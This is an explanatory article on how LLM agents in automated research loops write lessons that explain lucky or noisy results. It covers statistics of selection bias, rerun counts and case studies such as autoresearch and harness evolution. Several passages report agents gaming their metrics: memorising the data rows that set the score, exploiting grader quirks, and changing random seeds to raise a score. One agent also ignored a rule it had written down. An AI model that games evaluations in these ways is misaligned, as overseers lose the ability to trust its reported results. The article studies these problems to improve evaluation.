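# Post-hoc rationalisation in automatically generated explanations of what worked

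## How automated systems turn results into lessons

Post-hoc rationalisation means explaining an outcome after the fact with a story that fits it, without knowing or considering what actually caused it. The problem now arises in automated research, where a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text) tries something, gets a score, and writes a short account of why the attempt went well. The system then uses that account as advice for later attempts. If the attempt went well by luck, or for a reason the model missed, the advice is wrong, and its wording may not show this.

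A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it run commands, browse websites or edit files and that return the results to it. A run is one execution of an experiment or task, ending in a score or in success or failure. A trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did in that run. A lesson is a short reusable text that a model writes from past runs for agents to read in later ones.

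Agents now do a good deal of this work inside the companies that build them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings. An agent that directs experiments may also write up the conclusions, and a wrong conclusion that no person has read yet can then shape the next experiment.

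### The loop

Systems differ in detail, but the cycle runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent proposes a change: a new training setting, an edit to a program, another route through a website.
2. The harness runs it.
3. A scorer grades the run. This may be a test suite, a benchmark metric or another call to a language model.
4. The system keeps the change if the score is good enough and otherwise discards it.
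5. A language model reads the trajectory and the outcome and writes down why the run went as it did.
6. The harness stores the text.
7. In later runs the harness looks up stored texts that seem relevant and puts them in the agent's prompt.

Not every system has all seven steps. An agent that does tasks on websites, for example, has no program to improve, so only the text carries over from one run to the next.

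Agents have been learning from written notes for a few years. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a reflection on a failed attempt and read it before retrying the task. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an agent collected successes and failures over a set of training tasks and drew general insights from them to use on new tasks. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025), agents extracted reusable routines from past tasks, mainly on the web.

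*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that is easy to follow because its main experiments are small physics puzzles. One family involves a catapult whose range depends on a drop height the agent sets. An "actor" model works through a batch of puzzles with access to a simulator, and each trajectory receives a reward between −1 and +1 that combines the outcome with how efficiently the agent reached it. An "evolver" model compares high-reward with low-reward trajectories and updates a bank of skills and common mistakes. The best entries go into the actor's prompt for the next batch. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent has learned is stored as text.

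One stored catapult skill advises starting the search at a drop height of −0.5. Its stated reason is that drop height is the main control on range, and that a change of 0.25 moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2.0 units. This is a good lesson of its kind because anyone with the simulator could test it by changing the height. The entry also has a reward score of 0.93, but that number is derived from the average reward of the runs behind the skill, so it measures how well those runs went, not how certain the claim about drop height is.

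*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan et al., 2025) aimed at more general lessons, and several later papers reuse its design. When a task arrives, the harness finds the most similar past task in memory and pastes its lessons into the agent's instructions. After the agent does the task, the same underlying model reads the trajectory and labels it a success or a failure, because there is no answer key. A further model call turns the trajectory into at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short body. The harness adds these to memory without pruning.

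The "score" in this loop is therefore a model's estimate of whether the run succeeded. In *ReasoningBank*, a post on Google's research site, Yan and Lee (2026) report that the system is quite robust to errors in these labels. That may well be true of the agent's overall performance, but a lesson drawn from a failed run mislabelled as a success still explains a success that never happened.

### What the model receives and what it must write

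Ouyang and colleagues use different prompts for successes and failures. For a success, the model must analyse why the trajectory worked and summarise strategies that would transfer; for a failure, it must reflect on the causes and formulate lessons or preventive strategies. *ExpHarness* (2026) prints a lightly adapted version of the success prompt, whose central instruction is "You must first think why the trajectory is successful, and then summarize the insights." *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) uses the same line for agents that edit code.

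Neither printed prompt gives the model a way to answer that the run may have gone well by chance. Both also forbid specifics (values and strings in one, file names and details in the other) so that the lesson will generalise. That is sensible for reuse, but it removes information a later reader could have used to check the lesson.

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes ReMe, a system that attempts each training task eight times and keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts. For a successful attempt, the model must identify the key point that contributed to success, and for a failed one, the earliest key step that led to the poor result. If the two scores differ, ReMe uses a third prompt to have the model name the decision or action that separates the two attempts.

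ReMe's success prompt contains the task, the sequence of steps, some context, and a fixed sentence stating that the steps came from a successful trajectory. The model returns one to three insights, each with a "detailed description of the successful step pattern and why it works" and a confidence value, for which the template gives 0.8 as an example. The template has no slot for the results of other attempts, so the model writes the same sort of text whether the approach worked in one of eight attempts or in seven.

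Some of the resulting lessons are clearly sound. One is that when a user orders shares without naming a price, the agent should look up the current price and pass it to the order function, which requires one. In the comparison run without past experience, the agent made up a price and failed. Another lesson, from tasks involving everyday apps, is harder to assess. It attributes the better attempt's result to checking the interface specification before acting, handling login errors well, and searching notes precisely. Any one of these could have made the difference while the other two had no effect.

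ReMe uses a further model call to check each lesson for accuracy and other qualities. The printed prompt template supplies only the lesson and the condition for using it, not the trajectory, so the model can judge little more than whether the lesson sounds accurate. Later, the system deletes a lesson if it has been retrieved at least five times and has helped in no more than half of those cases. How many bad lessons this deletion rule catches depends on what counts as helping. If every success that follows a retrieval counts as help, a lesson with no effect would usually survive on tasks that the agent solves 70% of the time anyway.

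Other designers have written more demanding instructions. *CONTRAMEM* (2026) supplies several models' attempts at the same task and tells the lesson-writer to "isolate the causal decision". A prompt in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) includes the warning that the success tag "says nothing about individual moves". It requires at least two supporting trajectories for each recommendation and allows the list of recommendations to be empty. These rules are an improvement, but two successful trajectories can share a habit that had no effect on either outcome.

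*Trace2Skill* (2026) goes further when analysing failures. The model must write a minimal fix, re-evaluate the corrected output against the known answer, and revise its diagnosis if the output still fails. The success prompt, which the paper prints in abbreviated form, lists no such check and instead requires a pattern to cover every effective behaviour in the trajectory. The difference is understandable, because people already want to repair failures, and the repair also tests the diagnosis. Testing an explanation of a success requires removing the supposed cause and running the task again when the score already looks fine.

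Better wording has only a limited effect when a lesson is drawn from a single trajectory. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, point out that such a trace describes what occurred in one episode, not how the agent performs across tasks and executions. In their worked example, a coding agent adapts a repository to a new release of a library. It replaces a removed function everywhere, breaks something else, rolls the change back, adds a small compatibility wrapper and passes all the tests. A lesson-writer might credit the wrapper, the rollback or the habit of running the full test suite. The trace shows the order of events, but not what would have happened without any one of them. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system's trajectories: "successes do not reveal which intermediate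 steps were necessary rather than incidental".

### A small example

Suppose an agent is tuning the training of an image classifier. It lengthens the warm-up from 100 steps to 500. During warm-up, at the start of training, the size of each update gradually increases. The score rises from 70.6 to 71.8, so the agent keeps the change and writes, "A longer warm-up prevents unstable early updates and improves accuracy."

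Suppose someone runs the old setting four more times with nothing changed and gets 70.3, 71.9, 70.8 and 71.4. The spread among the five scores, including the original, is run-to-run noise. They average 71.0, and one of them beats the 71.8 from the long warm-up. If repeated runs with the long warm-up also average 71.0, then 71.8 was a lucky result, meaning a good score that came from noise and that we wouldn't expect an identical rerun to repeat.

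The model's sentence is a mechanism claim, since it states that a particular change caused a result, and how. It is also a post-hoc rationalisation, because the model wrote it to fit the score and had no evidence that could separate the warm-up's effect from noise. The sentence might still be true, since the label only describes how an explanation came about, and long warm-ups do sometimes stabilise training. An explanation written after the result is not always a rationalisation. If the agent had run both settings ten times each and recorded the instability directly, it would have had evidence for the same sentence.

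Once the sentence is stored, the system has a reason to choose long warm-ups in later runs. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, found that when lessons are written with ReasoningBank's instruction, a chance failure in one run can affect which tool the agent chooses in the next. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, found that learning from past runs made agents perform worse in a substantial share of the set-ups they tried.

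### Truth about the experiment and faithfulness to the model

Suppose the agent writes a fuller account: "I lengthened the warm-up because the loss was jumping early in training, and the score rose because the jumps stopped." This account contains two claims that discussions of AI explanations often confuse. The first is about the agent's reason for making the change. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it matches what actually produced the model's answer or choice. The second is about the experiment, and it is true if stopping the jumps raised the score. Both claims may be plausible, meaning that a reader finds them convincing, whether or not they are true.

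Sometimes jumps in the loss lead an agent to make a change, and the change works by removing them. But the agent can accurately report why it made the change and still be wrong about why the result improved. The gain may have come from noise or from another edit in the same run. Human scientists often make this mistake. Repeating the runs would expose it, but perfect access to the model's reasoning would not, because the reasoning contains the same error.

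In the less familiar reverse case, the explanation is right about why the change worked but wrong about why the agent made it. Suppose the agent copied the number 500 from a comment in a configuration file, then gave the explanation about the jumping loss without ever mentioning the comment. Careful experiments later confirm that the longer warm-up helps by stopping the jumps. The lesson about warm-up is safe to reuse, but the explanation is misleading about the agent, and a supervisor who relied on it would wrongly expect the agent to ignore such comments next time. The explanation can also be wrong about both, if the agent copied the number from the comment and the gain was due to noise.

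The two halves need different tests. Rerunning the training with different warm-ups tests whether the warm-up helped. To test whether the comment drove the choice, researchers can remove it and see whether the agent still picks 500. Experiments of this second kind make up most of the research on whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, is faithful, and a good result in them does not show that the warm-up helped.

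In the loops described above, the call that writes the lesson is usually not the call that made the choice. ReasoningBank and ReMe use the same model for both by default, but the lesson-writing call has to infer the agent's reasons from the trajectory, much as an outside reader would. Ouyang and colleagues also replace the observations in the trajectory with the agent's written thinking, because the observations are too long. If that thinking misreports why the agent made a choice, the lesson-writing call has little besides the actions to check it against.

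## How repeated trials make chance look like success

In the warm-up example, the agent changed one setting once. Automated loops try hundreds of changes and keep the best. A single useless change has only a small chance of an excellent score, but if a loop tries a hundred of them, at least one will probably score that well. Lucky results therefore make up a much larger share of the results that a language model then explains.

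The size of the problem depends on how much scores vary between identical runs. The examples below assume a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so about two-thirds of reruns score within 0.5 points of the true mean (the average over endless reruns). The five scores in the warm-up example varied slightly more.

### The best of a hundred useless changes

If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, the scores will all vary around the same true mean. Their average will be close to that mean, but the agent reports only the highest score. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest of 100 scores will be on average 2.51 standard deviations, or about 1.25 points, above the mean. A system with a true score of 71.0 would then appear to score about 72.25.

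This bias grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 0.77 points for 10 changes to 1.62 for 1,000. It is also proportional to the noise, so halving the noise would halve the bias. Getting the same reduction by trying fewer changes would mean stopping after about six.

The best score from many trials tends to be an overestimate, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. When someone reruns the winning change, its score tends to fall back towards its true mean (regression to the mean). If an agent edited something else before the rerun, it can easily mistake that fall for harm caused by the new edit.

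Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. The loop produced four versions at a time and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

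In one of Hu and Tang's tasks, the model sorted bank customers' queries by topic. Loops that selected instruction edits by their score on 16 questions raised that score by 12.5 points on average, but accuracy on separate questions fell by 0.6 points, which is not a detectable change. A model that explained the 12.5-point gain would have been explaining almost only noise. Hu and Tang tested only edits to instructions, with models of modest size, so their figures may not carry over to agents that write code. I expect the bias to have the same direction there, because it comes from the selection.

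### A log that shows steady progress

Many loops compare each new score with the best so far and keep any change that scores higher. Even if no change has any effect, such a loop will record a series of improvements, and we can calculate how many to expect.

After the baseline and the first change there are two scores. With no real difference between them, each is equally likely to be the higher, so the first change "wins" with probability 1/2. The second change has to be the highest of three scores, which has probability 1/3, and the hundredth has to be the highest of 101. The expected number of improvements is therefore

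1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/101 = H(101) − 1 ≈ 4.2,

where H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. This result needs independent runs and no tied scores, but it doesn't depend on the amount of noise or the shape of its distribution.

So a hundred useless changes produce about four apparent improvements, and the language model writes an explanation for each. On average, about two of the four come in the first ten tries and the rest are spread over the next ninety. A chart of the best score rises quickly and then flattens, just as it would if the agent had found the easy gains first.

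*Rehearse* (2026) examined the logs of an optimisation system called AutoSOTA and found that its progress slowed. The share of changes that improved the metric fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and the average gain among the successful changes fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If the noise stays the same while the gains shrink, luck accounts for a larger share of the late successes, so explanations of them deserve less trust than explanations of the early ones.

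*Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that carried on too long, in one run accepting five changes in a row although the starting score of 0.88 left little room to improve. The total gain reached 0.09 at the third change and then fell to 0.01. *Regimes* calls the last two acceptances coin-flips.

The best-so-far rule offers some protection, because every lucky score sets a higher threshold for the next change. If the loop instead reran the baseline before each comparison and kept anything higher, about 50 of the 100 useless changes would pass. But a higher threshold also blocks good changes. If the current best has a recorded score 1.25 points above its true mean, a change that really adds 0.5 points has only about a 7% chance of beating it in one run. The agent may then record that a useful change doesn't work.

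Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results were consistent with it, though they did not isolate it as the cause.

### How many of the wins are false

A stricter loop might keep a change only if it passes a statistical test. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas, of which 5% really help, and the test passes 60% of the ideas that help (its power) and 5% of those that don't (its false-positive rate).

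| | Ideas | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Really help | 50 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 950 | about 48 |

About 78 ideas pass and 48 of them do nothing, so about 61% of the wins are false. The share of wins that are real depends on how many of the ideas were good as well as on the false-positive rate, so a 5% false-positive rate doesn't mean that 95% of the wins are real, as people often assume. If 20% of the ideas helped, only a quarter of the wins would be false.

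In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting. A 5% success rate is near the bottom of that range and is more plausible late in a search than at the start.

The assumed test, however, may be unrealistically accurate. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran the unchanged code of a model-training benchmark 693 times. It estimated that a check with a single random seed would accept about one useless change in seven as an improvement, even if the check required a minimum gain. At that rate, about 136 of the 950 useless ideas would pass. Even if all 50 good ideas also passed, 73% of the ideas that passed would be useless.

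Accepting changes that aren't real improvements doesn't always hurt a system's performance. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) counted these false promotions under several acceptance rules. In three of its 30 runs (seeds 3 to 5), a rule that took the best-scoring candidate made 35 promotions, 6 of them false. Over all 30 runs, that rule still improved the system by an average of 7.04 points on held-out data. A much stricter rule, which required stronger evidence as it made more comparisons, improved it by only 2.35 points.

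An engineer who only wants a better system could reasonably choose the looser rule, but a lesson-writer would then have had six false successes to explain in those three runs. The paper's own method, REUSE, gained 7.02 points on average, and none of its ten promotions in the same three runs was false.

### How much of a winning score to believe

A single noisy score still contains some information about the true effect. If true effects vary around zero with standard deviation t, and the noise has standard deviation s, both following bell curves, the best estimate of the true effect behind a measured gain y is

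E[effect | y] = y · t² / (t² + s²).

If s = 0.5 as before and true effects typically differ by only t = 0.2 points, the fraction is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.14. The estimated true effect of the 1.25-point winner is then about 0.17 points. Statisticians call this reduction shrinkage. It is large because noise of 0.5 is much more likely than effects of 0.2 to produce a gain of 1.25. With t = 0.5, the estimate would be about 0.63 points.

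The formula assumes that the average change has no effect. If the average change lowers the score by 0.2 points, the estimate for the same winner becomes −0.2 + 0.14 × (1.25 + 0.2), which is almost zero. A loop could then record a gain of 1.25 points, its largest in 100 attempts, from a change that we should expect to have almost no effect.

In practice, nobody knows t in advance. Hu and Tang estimated the shrinkage from a loop's own records. This worked well on average in the runs where they could check it, but the estimate from any single run was imprecise. Someone who believes the agent's ideas are very good can choose a large t and keep most of the measured gain.

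This arithmetic also assumes that we know how many comparisons were made. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's "garden of forking paths" describes cases where we don't. A researcher may run only one analysis but would have chosen a different one had the data looked different, and those unused alternatives also raise the chance of a false finding. An agent has similar freedom when it chooses which metric to emphasise or when to stop.

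Careful researchers also face this problem. Hu and Tang added four more seeds to one experiment after seeing the first results, so they labelled the combined statistics exploratory. Readers of an automated log can make the same allowance only if the log records such decisions.

### Autoresearch

The best-known loop of this kind is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. A coding agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for a fixed time, and keeps the edit if the validation loss (the model's error on text set aside from training) falls. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the changes also worked on a model twice as deep, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2, an older language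 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The 20 improvements look very unlikely to have come from noise alone. If all 700 changes had been useless and the agent had kept every score above its best so far, the expected number of kept changes would be H(701) − 1, or about 6.1, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. Twenty is far more than that, though the comparison is rough because the published accounts don't establish that the 20 were exactly the edits that passed this rule.

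The result on the larger model is better evidence, since lucky scores on the small model would give no advantage there. However, that test combined all 20 changes. A few of them could have produced the whole 11% speed-up while the others did nothing, so the result is much stronger evidence for the combination than for any single explanation.

At least one kept change looks like luck. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a reader pointed out that the last "Kept Improvement" on the project's chart was titled "random seed 42 -> 137". The seed sets the random choices in training, such as the model's starting weights, and there is no general reason for 137 to be better than 42. Karpathy has acknowledged that an overnight win failed to reproduce in the next session. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing seeds among the known ways that loops with a single score improve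 that score without improving anything else.

A useless change to the learning rate could produce the best result by chance, just as a change of random seed can, but it would be harder to spot because the agent would have a plausible explanation for it.

The amount of noise in such a loop depends heavily on the hardware. *AutoScientists* (2026) used a team of agents in a similar setting, with five-minute training runs on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. It measured the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better, and reported noise across seeds of about 0.001. The agents reduced the loss from 0.99476 to 0.97769, an improvement of about 17 times the noise. They accepted seven improvements from what appear to have been about 75 experiments, when about four would be expected even if every change were useless. The total size of the improvements is therefore strong evidence that some of the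 changes worked, though their number is only weak evidence.

One of the seven steps lowered the loss by only 0.00042, less than half the noise. The agents confirmed it with a second seed, but with two runs of each setting the difference would still be uncertain by about 0.001. The recorded explanation, that the change allowed 2.2% more training steps, may well be right, but the measured loss is weak evidence for it.

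*Who Moved the Frontier?* measured the noise for a version of autoresearch on a Mac mini and got 0.038, which is 38 times as much. This is a rough estimate from 26 runs, but on that machine, comparing one run before a change with one run after could not have detected even the whole improvement that *AutoScientists* reported. Some effects were still large enough to detect, with a gain of about nine times the noise from halving the model's depth setting and about three times from halving the batch size (the amount of data behind each update). An agent can't tell whether a gain is large enough to distinguish from noise unless someone has measured the noise on the machine it uses.

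### Searching for probe designs at Google DeepMind

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into the same problem while looking for better safety tools. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers gave a basic probe design to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score well. AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 designs.

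Validation error dropped sharply near the start. Kramár and colleagues attribute much of that drop to "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to do better on the mix of errors they were scoring. On separate test data, the evolved designs improved on the original by less than the validation chart had suggested. The team therefore had AlphaEvolve train each design with several seeds before scoring it.

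The search did produce a real gain. On the test data, the weighted error fell from 3.53% for the original type of probe to 2.53% for the better evolved design, and a statistical comparison that accounted for seed selection favoured the evolved design in more than 96% of resamples. Someone who read only the validation chart would have correctly concluded that the search worked but misjudged how well.

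The same paper shows that a lucky seed can be useful. The researchers trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and chose the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced test loss slightly, by a median of 0.003. They could use that improvement because they would deploy the network that seed produced. In autoresearch the product is a recipe for training other models, and a lucky seed does not improve those models. In both cases, a lesson that one seed number is better in general would be wrong.

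Late in the search, the best programs also began to contain comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The team suspects these came from one of its own prompts, which asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. A program's high score is not evidence that such comments are true.

### Identical runs at IBM

Agents that do tasks rather than train models also produce noisy results. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that learns from past runs much as ReasoningBank does, but merges near-duplicate lessons into guidelines and records how many lessons went into each one. It also takes success or failure from the benchmark's official verdict, so wrong labels are much less of a problem.

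Two runs of an identical configuration of gpt-oss-120b completed 56.0% and 54.8% of the tasks, although the team had expected runs to be comparable because it had fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next word every time. The 1.2-point difference between the runs was as large as the team's measured lead over ACE, a rival memory method. After repeating the run, the team called the comparison a tie, though its system used only a seventh as much text per task.

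Between identical runs of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, while the overall score barely changed. Each of those tasks would give a system like ReMe a successful and a failed attempt to compare. A model asked for the decisive difference would probably find one, since no two trajectories are quite the same.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this noise to batching, in which a server processes several requests together. The researchers tested an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems, also at temperature zero, and it appeared to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. When they sent the requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4.

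IBM's team now treats differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise. Its main result is well above that threshold, since DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 79.8% to 89.3% with all 191 guidelines, a gain of 16 tasks. The team also tried smaller sets of guidelines, but each step up in size added only two to four tasks, which is within the noise. There is therefore good evidence that the full set helped, but little to support any explanation of why one step helped more than another.

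Counting how often a lesson recurs gives only limited protection against bad guidelines. One guideline, supported by many lessons, was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task that it had passed without the guideline. After the researchers reworded the guideline by hand, the agent passed the task again. The success rate on the hardest tasks also rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, but that is a difference of only about four tasks, which is within the team's own margin for noise. The trajectory, which showed the missed pages, is much stronger evidence for the correction than the score.

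## Checking that a gain is real

Researchers can check that a gain is real before they know its cause. The five main checks are rerunning with fresh seeds, testing on held-out tasks, correcting for the number of attempts, writing down a prediction in advance, and comparing with a simple method given the same budget. Each catches a different error, so a result can pass one and fail another.

### How many reruns

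With enough fresh-seed reruns of the old and new settings, lucky and unlucky scores average out, and a standard formula gives the number needed.

Suppose identical runs have a standard deviation of s, and the true difference between the two settings is d. After n runs of each setting, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

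n per arm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² ≈ 15.7 × s² / d²,

where an arm is one of the two settings. If s = 2 points and d = 1.5 points, this is 15.7 × 4 / 2.25, or about 28 runs per arm and 56 in total. Detecting half the difference would take four times as many. In the warm-up example, the five scores had a standard deviation of about 0.64, so checking for a true gain of 0.8 points would take about ten runs of each setting.

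*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports figures that fit the same formula. At the typical noise level it found, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

Published comparisons rarely come close to this. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) collected 171 results from nine papers on agents that improve their own prompts, notes or code. Across these results, the papers' proposed methods beat their strongest competitors by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only six were averaged over more than one run of the search. According to the paper, confirming a 3.4-point lead would take about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

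Those figures apply to comparisons of whole methods, which require repeating the entire search because each search produces a different prompt or program. Checking that one edited prompt beats the old one only requires rerunning those two prompts. Most lessons are claims of this narrower kind, which take less compute to test.

Running both settings on the same tasks and seeds can further reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired scores have a correlation of r, that number is multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the 28 runs per arm become 14.

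The formula also assumes that n is fixed in advance. An agent that tests after every rerun and stops at the first significant result will have a false-positive rate above 5%. *PACE* (2026) offers a test that allows stopping at any time. Hu and Tang compare it to a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and, on each question that exactly one of the two versions gets right, bets half the current stake on the new version. The system adopts the new version if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the two versions are equally good, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

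### Held-out tasks

Reruns can't detect a gain that exists only on the tasks used in the search. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked in identical loops on recordings of Quran recitation, and one of them memorised the rows of data that determined its score. Rerunning its program would have given the same excellent score every time, but a test on held-out data would have revealed the memorisation.

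A small held-out set measures a gain only roughly. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions from each loop on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gains, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. A set of that size can show that the gains reported for a group of loops are too high on average, but it can't confirm a 3-point gain in a single loop.

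Held-out data stops being independent once it influences the search. If an agent sees the result, changes its program and tests again on the same data, the second score partly reflects selection. The systems researcher Meiklejohn ran into the basic problem when he used an autonomous agent to develop a tool that recognises songs during live concerts. The agent produced a polished research notebook with clean code and persuasive charts, but the notebook's central claim failed on held-out recordings. He discarded the notebook because he had no independent evidence left for the path the research had taken.

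Testing on held-out tasks won't reveal that a gain comes from a faulty grader if the same grader scores those tasks. Zeng and colleagues examined benchmarks on which self-improving agents had reported unusually large gains. They took the original prompt and added only the one-sentence rule that seemed most responsible. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The rule typically exploited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After the team repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

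### Counting attempts and predicting results

A search over many changes produces some high scores by chance, as shown in the previous section. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 100 candidates, each has to pass at the 0.05% level instead of 5%. This raises the 15.7 in the formula to about 37.4, so the worked example needs 67 runs per arm instead of 28.

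The correction works only if the count includes everything the agent tried, including discarded candidates and alternative metrics. The guarantee in *PACE* is narrower because it limits the error of each decision, not of the whole run. Hu and Tang also point out that it covers one fixed candidate on fresh questions. A loop loses the guarantee if it reuses questions or picks the best of several candidates before testing.

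Writing down a prediction in advance settles choices that are hard to count, such as which metric to report. For the warm-up example, the prediction might be: "500 steps will beat 100 by at least 0.5 points in average validation accuracy over 20 new seeds." If the gain is 0.1 points, the agent can't switch to a metric that shows a larger gain and call the prediction correct.

Hu and Tang registered their main study in this way. As they predicted, scores were less inflated in loops with more selection questions. They also expected more questions to produce larger real gains, but found this on a question-sorting task and not on school mathematics. If they had not registered both tasks, they could have reported only the question-sorting result.

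An agent may not follow what it has written down. Meiklejohn's agent wrote a second notebook that explicitly rejected a rule for cutting recordings into 90-second segments, then used that rule in its first implementation. A program outside the agent's control should therefore store the prediction and score the result. Even then, a correct prediction may rest on a wrong mechanism. The longer warm-up could perform better across 20 new seeds for some reason other than steadier early updates.

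### Harness evolution against repeated attempts

A system that improves itself makes many attempts, and making many attempts can by itself raise a score. A matched-budget baseline tests for this by giving a simple method the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, applied this check to systems that rewrite an agent's harness in response to its results. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method began with the same minimal harness, which gave the model a command line and nothing else. The budget was five attempts per task, and the methods spent it differently:

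- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and submits one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each informed by a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution attempts all the tasks, revises a single shared harness, and repeats this over five rounds.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task between attempts.

In one experiment the methods had no unit tests (small programs that check whether the work is correct), so in parallel sampling the model chose which attempt to submit. In another, the methods had access to the test results, and parallel sampling submitted any attempt that passed. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models and two runs. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single submission, and pass@5 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts.

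| | No unit tests, pass@1 | Unit tests, pass@1 | Unit tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, harness evolution scored slightly lower than the starting harness, while five plain attempts gained about 4 points. GPT-5.4 fared worst under harness evolution, falling from 75.3 to 69.7.

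With unit tests, comparing 69.7 with 82.0 exaggerates the difference. Parallel sampling used the tests to pick its submission, so its 82.0 is the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts passed. The comparable figure for harness evolution is 79.0. The 3-point gap is not much larger than the noise, since the unchanged starting harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4 in one experiment and 56.9 in the other. The results therefore don't establish that harness evolution is much worse than repeated attempts, but they do show that most of its apparent success came from having five attempts, because a single attempt with the evolved harness gained only 2.1 points.

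An evolved harness would still be valuable if it helped on new tasks, since parallel sampling needs five attempts at each one. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving the harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on another 10, and scoring it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. When the team doubled the budget to ten for Opus 4.6, the evolved harness scored 0.3 points below the original.

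The team interprets this as overfitting to the search tasks. That may be right, but the single-attempt gain in the main experiment was small, so there was little of it to lose. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could also have missed a real improvement of 2 or 3 points.

The result for games was very different. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar visual puzzles by playing them, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. Wang and colleagues compared sequential refinement under a fixed harness with harness scaling, allowing 2,000 actions per game. Across 25 games, harness scaling raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. With Opus, 19 games improved and only 4 got worse, so a few lucky games can't explain the increase.

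One game shows how this could happen. An agent that could revise only its notes misread the symbols on the screen and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. An agent that could also write tools wrote one to compare symbols and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

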